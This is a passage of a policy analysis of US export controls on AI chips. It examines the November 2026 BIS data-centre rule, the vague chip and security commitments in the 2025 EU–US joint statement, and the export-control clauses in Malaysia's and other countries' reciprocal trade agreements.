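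Data-centre operators will also lose business, especially where they built expecting Chinese demand. While AI chips are scarce, operators can rent theirs to someone else, perhaps at a somewhat lower price. An operator with a long contract and a loan to repay is worse off, and 90 days is a short time to replace such a large customer.

Some of the lost customers will use Chinese chips instead, and their money will help Huawei and others improve them. How much this matters depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Chinese factories could make more good chips but lack buyers, the control will increase their sales. If they already sell everything they can make, the extra demand will mostly raise prices for the time being, and Chinese developers will have less computing power in total. The second case seems more likely in the short run, given the US restrictions on the equipment these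 factories need. Over a decade, the first effect could become larger.

The burden of checking customers is easier to estimate. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about 13 million dollars a year to rent. A cloud company that signs a contract of that size can afford to find out who owns the customer. Checking is harder with resellers, or if many small customers have to be counted together. It is also harder for European operators, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down the general public's access to registers of beneficial owners in 2022. They will often have to rely on what the customer tells them.

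China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule but did not specify them, EconoTimes reported. If China acts on the warning, a European operator could face pressure from both the US and Chinese governments over one contract.

### What Congress has proposed

The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. A delivery from California to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, and BIS describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". If so, a Chinese company that the rule prevents from renting a thousand H100s in Frankfurt might still be able to rent them in Virginia, a difference that would be hard to explain to a European government.

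Two bills are relevant to this gap. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access itself, without having to find that a chip was exported or transferred. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

The other bill, the Cloud Security Act, is weaker. Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, introduced it on 26 June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It concerns foreign adversaries that rent from US-based cloud providers. It would allow those providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, but would not require them to check who their customers are. Gottheimer said the bill would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report misuse.

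## What the EU promised in the 2025 joint statement

On 27 July 2025, President Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland. The joint statement followed on 21 August. AI chips come up only in the fifth of its 19 points, after the EU's stated intention to buy $750 billion of American energy through 2028.

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) has three sentences on chips. The EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also "plans to work with the United States" to adopt and maintain technology security requirements modelled on the American ones, to prevent technology from leaking to destinations of concern. The United States "will endeavour to facilitate such exports" once the requirements are in place.

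### What the verbs commit anyone to

For chips, the statement uses "intends", so a government that changes its mind may disappoint its partner but has not broken a promise. The wording is firmer elsewhere. The United States "commits" to a tariff ceiling of 15 per cent for most European goods, and the EU "confirms that it will not" introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies would like to collect from large online services. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement* calls the whole document a political text that is "not legally binding", so the choice of verb mostly affects how strongly the other side can complain.

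The promise on security is even weaker. The EU plans only to work with the United States on adopting security requirements, which it could do for years without adopting any. The White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025) does make US rules the model, with the words "in line with those of the United States", and nothing in it suggests that Washington would adjust its own.

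The United States commits only to try to facilitate chip exports to the EU, and only once the EU has the security requirements in place. It does not promise licences, quantities or dates. It could hardly promise delivery, because Nvidia and its competitors decide which customers they supply first.

The EU and the United States left most of the practical questions open. They did not say which American requirements they meant, and in August 2025 there was no obvious candidate, because BIS had just shelved the AI Diffusion Rule and had no general set of security rules for data centres in allied countries. They did not name the destinations of concern. They set an end date for the energy purchases but not for the chip purchases or the requirements. They also did not appoint a committee or arbitrator to decide when the requirements are "in place", so in practice the United States would decide,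 since it acts last.

In its questions and answers, the Commission describes the promise more narrowly, saying that the EU "only commits to work closely with the US" to keep the most advanced AI chips out of the hands of "untrustworthy parties". It does not mention American requirements there. It also refers to parties, whereas the joint statement refers to destinations, and the difference could matter. A Chinese-owned company in Munich is not in a destination of concern, but a US official might well consider it an untrustworthy party.

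Export controls come up again in point 19, where the two sides agree to strengthen their "economic security alignment", partly by cooperating on export controls and on the screening of inbound and outbound investment. "Agree" is stronger than "intends", but they agree only to cooperate, and they leave the details to "further implementation measures". The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, concluded from the text that the EU would not automatically align its economic security rules with those of the United States. It also reported that Washington would ease its rules on European exports of advanced chipmaking tools in return for closer alignment, but the joint statement contains no such offer. Point 14 concerns export restrictions that third countries impose on critical minerals, so it does not apply to chips.

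### What changed between July and August

The announcements of July 2025 were about sales. Von der Leyen said that American chips would "power our AI gigafactories", the very large data centres that the Commission wants companies to build in Europe, and would help the United States keep its technological edge. According to Export Compliance Daily's *EU to Buy AI Chips, LNG Under Trade Deal With US* (2025), the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, welcomed the "clarity" that Europeans could buy the best chips and counted it among the deal's important strategic achievements. The White House did not reply to the publication's request for details.

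The White House's *The United States and European Union Reach Massive Trade Deal* (2025) gives figures for energy ($750 billion) and investment ($600 billion) but none for chips, mentioning only "major commercial agreements" in sectors including semiconductors. It already includes the sentence on cooperation in export controls, in almost the same words as the August joint statement. The Commission gave the figure of 40 billion for chips, in euros, as the law firm Akin Gump recorded in *EU Pledges to Buy €40 Billion of US AI Chips* (2025).

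The August joint statement gave the amount as $40 billion, while the Commission's questions and answers still gave it as €40 billion. At the rate of $1.14 to the euro that the Associated Press used a year later, €40 billion is $45.6 billion, a difference of $5.6 billion. Nobody seems to have corrected the discrepancy, though one would expect a correction if either side had planned to hold the other to the amount.

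The more important change was the new security requirements, which neither side had announced in July. Other promises became vaguer. In the July fact sheet, the EU "will purchase" the energy and "will invest" the $600 billion, but in the August statement it "intends to procure" the energy and European companies "are expected to" invest. Thompson Hine also noticed the shift in tone. The most likely explanation is that the Commission wanted wording it could defend to 27 member states, while Washington wanted some assurance about where the chips would end up.

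Šefčovič described that assurance to journalists on the day of publication. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments*, American officials had told him they wanted to be sure that chips sold to Europe "will stay in Europe" and that nobody would ship them elsewhere. He added that this was "nothing new for us" and that many European buyers were ready to put safeguards in place. As he described it, the clause is about physical re-export, and he did not mention remote access.

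### Who would buy $40 billion of chips

The Commission does not buy chips for companies, although the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together. In its questions and answers, the Commission described itself as a facilitator of energy purchases and left the buying to others. It gave no such explanation for chips, but its position is similar.

Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist and former Google executive, made the most detailed attempt to work out where the money would come from, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. The joint undertaking through which the EU buys supercomputers had $464 million for 2024 and up to $929 million more through 2027. The Commission and the member states were gathering a little over $2 billion for AI factories, publicly supported computing centres for researchers and start-ups. The Commission also hoped for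 more than $23 billion of investment in up to five gigafactories, but had not yet awarded anything. The total is about $26 billion, much of which has to pay for buildings and running costs.

The plans have grown since. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the Commission had opened bidding for seven sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission offers €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors, for a total of about $34 billion. Even if the builders spent all of it on American chips, they would fall $6 billion short of the $40 billion in the joint statement. If each chip costs $40,000 with its share of the server (an assumption, since prices vary a good deal), 700,000 chips would cost $28 billion, leaving $6 billion for land, buildings, cooling and power.

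The gap closes quickly, however, if private data centres count. The EU's "computing centres" could mean those it helps fund or all those on its territory. According to a Commission report that McNeil cites, the five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American. If their purchases for data centres in Dublin or Frankfurt count, the EU might reach $40 billion without any European buyer changing its plans. Chavez considered including member states' own purchases but thought this would be politically and fiscally difficult. He did not discuss the American cloud companies, whose purchases would cost European governments nothing.

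It is also unclear which chips are American. Since TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, a European customs officer may well record it as Taiwanese. This matters a lot for a trade deal meant to reduce the American deficit, because a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Germany adds nothing to American goods exports, however much Nvidia earns from it. It hardly matters for export control, because the foreign direct product rule covers the chip anyway.

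### What Washington had to offer

On paper, sending H100s to any country still required a licence in August 2025, because the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was still in the EAR. The rule had a licence exception for close allies, including France, Germany and eight other EU countries. The remaining 17 EU countries, including Poland and Austria, would have faced limits on quantity. CEPA's article puts all EU countries in the restricted tier, but only those 17 were in it.

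In practice, the French company needed a licence only if it failed the headquarters test, because BIS was not enforcing the rule and BIS's older requirements did not cover any destination in the EU. The US was therefore offering to ease a trade that ordinarily needed no US licence anyway.

Chip exports to the EU did not depend on licences, so the EU could keep buying chips without adopting new safeguards. The condition in the third sentence would have had force only if Washington had first imposed a restriction that it could then lift. Export Compliance Daily took the statement to suggest that the United States would not export the chips until the EU had improved its safeguards, which would have been a natural reading if exports had required licences.

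The US government could still restrict chip exports to Europe. CNAS's *What the U.S.-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* (2025) noted that, within about two weeks of the statement, Trump threatened to restrict exports of AI chips to Europe. BIS could also have resumed enforcing the worldwide requirement, since it did not delete the text until November 2026. The EU therefore stood to gain some protection against future restrictions, though the US had promised only to make an effort.

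The BIS rule of November 2026 partly changed this. It requires a licence for deliveries to European data centres that sell a lot of computing power to Chinese-owned customers, so there is now a class of exports to the EU that Washington could facilitate. Washington created this obstacle without waiting for the EU's requirements. A French company with only French customers is no worse off than before.

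### The law of June 2026

The EU took ten months to pass a law carrying out its side of the Turnberry deal. The Commission proposed two regulations in August 2025 to lower duties on American goods. Members of the European Parliament then froze the work while Trump threatened new tariffs (Corlin, 2026, *Four things to know one year after the Turnberry agreement*). In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the 2025 tariffs were illegal, and the White House had to reimpose them on another legal basis. Trump then demanded that the EU finish by 4 July, the 250th anniversary of American independence, or face duties of 25 per cent on cars (Huang, 2026, *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards*).

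Parliament approved the legislation on 16 June by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions, according to Stan's *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (2026). The main law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 25 June and has applied since 1 July.

The members of Parliament had used the delay to add safeguards. The regulation expires on 31 December 2029 unless the EU extends it, and the Commission must assess its effects by the end of June that year, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The Commission can also suspend the lower duties. One ground, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*, is that the United States still charges tariffs of more than 15 per cent on products made from European steel and aluminium at the end of 2026.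 Another, also related to American tariffs, is that Washington fails to address the EU's concerns about goods that had the 15 per cent ceiling until 24 February 2026.

This law does not cover chips or security requirements. Its title refers to customs duties and tariff quotas, and the law firm Abreu Advogados describes it as implementing the EU's tariff commitments. Lower duties could not have helped with the chip purchases, because computers and integrated circuits already enter the EU duty-free under a World Trade Organization agreement from the 1990s. The Commission must report every quarter on American exports of the goods the law covers, according to the news site EUbusiness, but those reports may never mention chips because there are no duties on them to lower.

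Parliament voted on the tariffs but not on the technology promise. To oblige companies to meet security requirements, the Commission would need another legal act, or it could write conditions into the gigafactory contracts. Neither the Commission nor the US government appears to have published any requirements by early December 2026, even in draft, or a timetable for them. The same is true of the full agreement that the EU and the US said in August 2025 they would "promptly document".

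### Whether anyone is counting

The Commission does track other promises. According to Corlin's review of the deal's first year, it has reported that European companies pledged to invest €242 billion in the United States and that EU buyers imported or contracted for more than $250 billion of energy in 2025 alone. The review gives no figure for chips. In another anniversary review, *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep*, Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026) judged that many of the commitments were proving hard to fulfil and that the energy commitment had never been realistic.

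The trade economist Simon Evenett seems to have published the only count of chip purchases. His *One Year Since Turnberry* (2026) compares the first nine months after the deal took effect, from September 2025 to May 2026, with the same months a year earlier. American exports of integrated circuits to the EU rose from $2.0 billion to $3.2 billion, an average of $0.36 billion a month. To reach $40 billion by the end of 2028, the date the joint statement sets for energy, the EU would have to average $1 billion a month over the 40 months from September 2025. Evenett treats the recorded figure as an upper limit because the customs category also includes many chips unrelated to AI, and he concludes that the purchases are "not on track".

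The arithmetic is right, but Europeans could be spending several times this figure on American AI chips, and no public statistic would show it. Evenett used American export statistics for integrated circuits alone. These exclude chips that go to Europe directly from Taiwan and complete servers, which customs officers classify as computers. Most AI chips reach a data centre in one of these two ways. Evenett's data show only that exports of bare chips from the United States have grown, but by far too little to meet the pledge on their own.

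Events in late 2026 suggest that new security requirements are unlikely. In November the US wanted to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that at the end of the month Commissioner Šefčovič defended the EU's existing export controls as "effective" and insisted there was "no leakage". He was responding to a US bill that could hit ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The dispute was about machines rather than AI chips, but Šefčovič will find it awkward to propose a law against leakage after denying that there is any.

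### What the passage is worth

Some early reports treated the passage as a real change in policy. Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reported that the EU would match American security requirements to get access to sensitive technology. Bermingham (2025), in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*, described the EU as "cleaving closer to Washington" and pointed out that the statement never mentions China, although "destinations of concern" is a common euphemism for it. He thought Washington had given up limiting which EU countries could buy chips but still expected to control where the chips went afterwards.

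Chavez thought the passage was mostly symbolic. He called it "classic memorandum of understanding language", with no buyer, schedule or funding for the headline figure and no guarantee of supply in return. He thought its practical effect would be neutral, but could become negative if new conditions slowed European purchases. He expected the United States to approve individual operators and sites, and perhaps to inspect them, which would in effect restore the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Chavez is an adjunct fellow, published a summary of the same article, so the two think tanks should count as one critic.

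An article on EUbusiness objected to fulfilling the pledge at all, arguing that buying so many American chips would undermine the EU's goal of technological independence. (It put the figure at "up to" $40 billion, where the joint statement has "at least".) But the EU has no chipmaker that could replace Nvidia in the next few years, so refusing American chips would mostly leave it with fewer data centres. A better-founded worry is that the EU would depend on one government's goodwill for spare parts and the next generation of chips.

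In its defence, the Commission pointed to that dependence and argued that its AI factories need "secure and undisrupted access" to American chips. Šefčovič promised a "steady supply". He said the Diffusion Rule was one of the first issues he raised in the trade talks, and that the countries in the lower tier were unhappy about it. This fairly describes what the EU wanted, and equal treatment for all 27 countries was worth having. But BIS had announced the end of the rule more than two months before Turnberry, so the joint statement at most made it slightly more embarrassing for Washington to bring the tiers back.

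Chavez was right about the purchases. The $40 billion figure is not binding, and companies that need chips will buy them anyway. His forecast of site-by-site approvals has not come true for ordinary European buyers, although the November 2026 rule does require data centres to monitor who their customers are. The sentence on security is as vague as the purchase figure but may prove more important. American officials can cite it whenever they want Europe to adopt a new control, and they can back the request with tariffs or a licence requirement. The Commission can cite its own interpretation in reply, and no one has the authority to settle the disagreement.

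Even a binding text might not have aligned EU policy with US policy. Geoffrey Gertz, also of CNAS, concluded from other American trade deals that a binding promise to align with US economic security measures "provides no guarantee of on-the-ground policy alignment".

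## Export-control clauses in the agreements with Malaysia, Taiwan and others

Malaysia made a binding promise on export controls, which the EU avoided. On 26 October 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* in Kuala Lumpur. The text is in the World Trade Institute's (WTI) treaty database. None of the agreement's articles mentions AI chips, but Article 5.2 covers export controls in general, in four paragraphs of very different strength.

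### Malaysia's Article 5.2

Paragraph 1 gives Malaysia three duties. It must cooperate with the United States in regulating sensitive technology through the existing multilateral regimes, groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement whose members agree on lists of goods to control. It must also "align with all unilateral export controls" that the United States has "in force", and it must keep "its companies" from undercutting those controls or backfilling. Malaysia belongs to none of the main regimes, but its national list already draws on theirs, so the first duty changes little. The second matters most for AI chips because the United States adopted its chip rules alone.

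The agreement does not define "align". The word could mean that Malaysia must write the same restrictions into its own law, or only that it must not work against them. The first reading is more natural, because Malaysia is to act "through its domestic regulatory process", which it would not need merely to avoid working against the restrictions. Under that reading, Malaysia would have to require a permit for sending an H100 to China, apply the headquarters test to buyers in Johor and, since November 2026, check whom its large data centres serve.

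That last item depends on reading "in force" as in force at any given time, not just at signature. The affiliates rule supports this reading. It was in force at signature, but BIS suspended it about two weeks later, so a duty fixed at signature would require Malaysia to apply a rule that the US itself had suspended. But if the duty changes with US law, Malaysia has agreed to follow rules that it had not seen when it signed. One of them now requires a US licence for selling AI chips from one Malaysian company to another. It is hard to believe that the Malaysian negotiators meant to promise help with that, though the word "all" covers it.

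The duty on backfilling goes further than US law can. If Washington stops American companies from selling a certain component to Chinese chip factories, a company in Penang might begin to supply a substitute that contains no American parts and is made without American technology. The Penang company would break no US rule, because the EAR do not apply to the substitute. Malaysia would still have to stop it, because it has promised to "ensure" that "its companies" do not backfill. It is unclear whether that term includes the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group, which is the case most likely to cause trouble.

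Paragraph 2 concerns companies and people on the Entity List and the US Treasury's sanctions lists. It requires Malaysia only to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' transactions with them, as far as Malaysian law permits. Malaysia could probably meet this obligation by holding serious talks. The cautious wording is understandable, since Malaysian governments have long maintained that they recognise only United Nations sanctions. But the paragraph is broader than the US rules in one respect, because it refers to transactions in general. The Entity List restricts trade in items subject to the EAR, so it allows a Malaysian furniture maker to sell desks to Huawei.

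Under paragraph 3, Malaysia has to "explore" a mechanism for screening foreign investment. Under paragraph 4, if the United States determines that Malaysia is cooperating on shared security issues, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls and investment reviews. The paragraph sets no criteria for either decision and does not commit the United States to granting licences. The EU got slightly more, since the United States said it would try to facilitate exports.

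### What happens if Malaysia does not comply

Under Article 7.4, a party that believes the other has broken the agreement may reconsider its terms and "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law". It should first give notice and seek consultations, but only "when practicable". There is no panel or arbitrator. If American officials concluded that Malaysia had failed to align because it does not police chip sales inside the country, they could raise a tariff or restrict an export without proving the failure to anyone, as long as a US statute allowed it.

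Malaysia formally has the same right. It could raise its duties on American goods if the United States broke a promise, but because it sells far more to the United States than it buys, it would put more of its own exports at risk than American ones.

The same article also lets either side impose additional tariffs for several reasons, including economic or national security, so the United States could raise its tariffs on Malaysian goods even if Malaysia had copied every BIS rule.

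Either party can also leave under Article 7.5, by written notice that takes effect after 180 days. It needs no reason.

The agreement's one specific tariff penalty, in Article 5.3, applies to Malaysia's trade agreements with other countries, not to export-control violations such as smuggling H100s. If Malaysia concludes a trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", as one with China might, and consultations fail, the United States may terminate its own agreement with Malaysia and restore the tariff rate it announced in April 2025. That rate was 24 per cent, compared with the 19 per cent Malaysia later negotiated.

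### The permit rule of July 2025

Before Malaysia signed its agreement, its trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic items, so the ministry relied on a catch-all section of the Act, which covers unlisted goods when the person handling them knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse them. That person must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment. The ministry presented the permit requirement as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

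The rule is useful because it brings the shipment under Malaysian law, even though a smuggler is unlikely to give the government the required 30 days' notice. If a data-centre company in Malaysia sends a server on to Shenzhen, customs officers at Port Klang now have their own legal grounds to hold it, and a Malaysian prosecutor can bring a case without relying on the EAR. German customs officers cannot hold a shipment just because it lacks a US licence.

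The rule applies only to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It does not cover the earlier sale within Malaysia, which the United States treats as an in-country transfer, or renting, since the chips stay where they are. The phrase "of US origin" is also a problem because customs forms may list Taiwan as the origin of Nvidia's chips. The ministry surely meant to include Nvidia's products, but a defence lawyer could argue that the wording excludes them.

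The timing suggests that Malaysia hoped to prevent stricter US controls. Ten days before the announcement, Bloomberg had reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS did not impose such a restriction until November 2026, sixteen months later. The permit rule may have contributed to this delay, but the US government had other reasons to wait, including uncertainty about what should replace the AI Diffusion Rule. If the permit rule did contribute, Malaysia gained more from an ordinary use of its own law than it has visibly gained from the treaty.

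### The dispute over sovereignty

The agreement was unpopular in Malaysia. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, critics considered it rushed and lopsided, and thought the "poison pill" on trade deals with other countries might infringe national sovereignty. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* says that Tengku Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister who negotiated the agreement, admitted before leaving office that it was lopsided. China's Commerce Ministry told Malaysian officials in November 2025 that it had grave concerns about the agreement.

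*Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, published on the website of Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, describes the agreement as more targeted and flexible than a full free trade agreement. It lists regulatory cooperation among the agreement's contents, under which the two sides would align standards where possible "without compromising national laws or sovereignty".

This describes the legal mechanism correctly. No BIS rule becomes Malaysian law until a Malaysian authority adopts it, and Malaysia can leave the agreement. But "where possible" is the ministry's phrase, and paragraph 1 of Article 5.2 has no such limit. Article 5.1, on import restrictions, requires Malaysia to match American measures only "to address a shared economic or national security concern", and lets it agree instead on a timeline acceptable to both sides. A Malaysian minister could use either provision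 to refuse, but the paragraph on export controls contains neither.

The poison pill matters less than critics claimed. Either side may terminate the agreement for any reason, so a special right to terminate it over a deal with China adds little except the threat of restoring the old tariff. Malaysia's promise to follow "all" US export controls restricts its policy more, because BIS can change what the promise requires whenever it publishes a new rule, as it did in November 2026.

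### Taiwan, Indonesia and the looser texts

Article 5.2 of Taiwan's February 2026 agreement also deals with export controls, but it specifically mentions the diversion of advanced semiconductors. This promise is easier to judge than one to align with every American control, because officials can at least count inspections, seizures and prosecutions in cases of diverted chips. The two sides signed through the offices that stand in for embassies, because the United States does not formally recognise Taiwan.

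Taiwan is also better placed to keep its promise. It has its own permit system for strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Most AI chips are made there, so Taiwanese officials can examine an order before the chips leave the factory. This helps against a shell company that orders directly from a manufacturer, but much less against a buyer in Singapore who receives a server lawfully and resells it six months later, because the Taiwanese authorities have no more access to the buyer's warehouse than BIS has.

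Cambodia signed on the same day as Malaysia and accepted much the same export-control duties. Indonesia signed an agreement with a similar clause on 19 February 2026. The clause matters more in Indonesia, where a telecoms company had already given a Shanghai developer access to thousands of Blackwell chips. In October 2025, Thailand agreed only to a framework for a later agreement.

Britain's text is much weaker. In the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, which is expressly non-binding, Britain and the United States stated an intention to cooperate on export controls and investment security. The table compares Malaysia's clauses with the British and European promises.

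| Text | Verb | Object | Trigger | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Article 5.2(1) | "shall" align and ensure | All US unilateral export controls; backfilling by Malaysian companies | A US control in force | Action under domestic law; termination on 180 days' notice | Signed October 2025; unratified in June 2026 |
| Malaysia, Article 5.2(2) | "shall cooperate", with a view to restricting | Transactions with entities on US lists | A US listing | As above | As above |
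| Malaysia, Article 5.2(4) | The US "may" take into account | Malaysia's cooperation | A US determination | None if the US gives no reward | As above |
| United Kingdom, 2025 deal | Intends to cooperate | Export controls and investment security | None | None | Non-binding |
| EU, joint statement | "plans to work with" the US | Technology security requirements | None | None | Non-binding |

The upper and lower rows differ less in practice than in wording. If Malaysia breaks a promise in its agreement, the US can take whatever action US law allows, and US law allows much the same action against a government that has promised nothing.

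### How the Supreme Court removed the tariff

In return for its promises, Malaysia received a 19 per cent ceiling on the so-called reciprocal tariff, which the president had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act did not authorise such tariffs. According to Focus Malaysia's *Trade deals in limbo as ASEAN awaits ratification window*, Trump quickly ordered a global 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. For the time being, a country that had promised to follow US export controls was therefore hardly better off than one that had not.

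Two days after the ruling, Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, confirmed that the government had signed the agreement but not ratified it, according to The Vibes' *Putrajaya adopts cautious stance after US court overturns Trump tariffs* (2026). In March he said the agreement was "not on hold" but "no longer there", according to The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* reports that the government retracted this the next day and then confirmed it again the day after. RANE noted that neither side had produced a written notice of termination.

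A US court cannot void an agreement between two governments. Griffith University's account describes the emergency tariff as the legal instrument on which the entire agreement rested. That is true of the bargain, but the text does not make Malaysia's duties under Article 5.2 depend on any particular American tariff law. Those duties were not yet binding because Malaysia had not completed its legal procedures. Under Article 7.2, the agreement enters into force 60 days after the two governments have notified each other that their procedures are complete.

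Signature alone has some legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Johari's statements in March might have made that clear if the government had not contradicted him between them. In any case, the duty is weak, and a country does not breach it merely by delaying a new law on chips.

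The delay in ratification did Malaysia little harm at first. Its trade with the United States rose by 10.1 per cent in the first four months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). Meanwhile, the US government turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act as a more durable way to impose tariffs. Section 301 allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices after an investigation.

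The first of these tariffs, imposed over forced labour, took effect on 24 July as the temporary one expired. Rates ranged from 10 to 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 economies, and Malaysia's was 10 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, attributed the lower rate to the labour reforms that Malaysia had promised. On that account, the discount of up to 2.5 percentage points came from commitments on labour rather than on export controls.

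The second set of tariffs is still a proposal. On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative determined that excess industrial capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). The rates in China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) give some idea of how much an agreement now lowers a country's tariff. Vietnam's rate would be 20 per cent with an agreement and up to 35 per cent without one, while India's would be 17 per cent with one and up to 25 per cent without. Malaysia's proposed rate is 18 per cent, but Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that it could rise to 25 per cent if Washington is dissatisfied with the continuing talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement.

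Washington is thus threatening seven percentage points of tariffs over an agreement that Malaysia never ratified. Johari declared the agreement void in March but now invokes it to hold the total tariff to 19 per cent, arguing that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early. Both governments treat the text as a record of their commitments to each other, whether or not it is binding. The public hearing is on 25 January, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The final rates are due in the first quarter of 2027.

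The inducement has therefore partly returned, but it has little to do with chips. Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia signed export-control clauses and face 18 per cent, as does Thailand, which had only a framework. Taiwan made a specific promise on diversion and the EU made a vague one, but both face 15 per cent. Singapore has no such clause and faces 10 per cent. Trade balances, investment pledges and many other things influence these rates, but it is impossible to tell from the rates which governments made the stricter promises on export controls.

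### The test of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Malaysia and Indonesia had already signed export-control clauses but were not exempted, which suggests that signing does not mark a country as a trusted partner.

BIS justified the requirement by the risk of diversion, which it called "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later. These standards differ because a busy trading port will always have a higher-than-normal risk, since more goods change hands there, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on what the local government does about it. Malaysia's cooperation should have counted under the second standard. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

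The concern had evidence behind it, since Malaysian authorities were already investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm, on suspicion of diverting chips to China. BIS would also have had good reason to discount a clause that was not in force and that Malaysia's own minister had called void. Signing the agreement also did not by itself provide inspectors to enforce it.

But the exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States does not depend on what the host government does. Their suppliers only have to report the transactions, as Morrison Foerster notes.

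Suppose Google, a Malaysian company and a German company each order a hundred servers with H100 chips for their data centres in Johor. Google's supplier can ship after filing a report, while the other two suppliers have to apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a decision. The German company could have had the same servers delivered to Frankfurt without a licence, provided it did not plan to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. The Malaysian company has no such alternative at home, although its government is the one that promised to align with US controls.

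The argument for this distinction is that an American parent company is within reach of US courts and has much to lose, so BIS can enforce the rules against it without a foreign government's help. But a large American cloud company may also have dishonest resellers or staff abroad. The exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage that was not necessary for reducing diversion. BIS could have offered the same treatment to any operator that accepted inspections and reported its customers, or used paragraph 4 of Article 5.2 to recognise Malaysia's permit rule.

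Malaysia and Indonesia signed export-control clauses but ended up with the same requirement on chips as three countries that had signed none. BIS's threats against governments that tolerate evasion also apply to both signatories and non-signatories. This does not prove that signing was worthless, since Washington might have restricted Malaysia and Indonesia earlier or more harshly without the clauses. Taiwan also signed one and is not among the five countries, though it would be odd to declare the main source of the chips a diversion risk on the same grounds as a country through which they are resold.

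### Malaysia without a list

Malaysia's first response was cooperative. Johari told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), which put investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once he had the official requirements. A deputy minister promised parliament that AI chip shipments would be reviewed with help from customs, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

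On 1 December, Anwar told parliament that he accepts a US condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but refuses any condition that would stop Chinese companies from making chips in Malaysia for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). None of the agreement's articles contains the condition he accepted, so he may have been describing a new American demand. His refusal is hard to reconcile with Article 5.2. If a Chinese company's factory in Penang supplied China with advanced chips that American companies may not sell there, the US government would call it backfilling.

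On the same day, Johari told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because Malaysia had no proper records of who bought the chips. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and proposed that Washington supply a list of the importing firms, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

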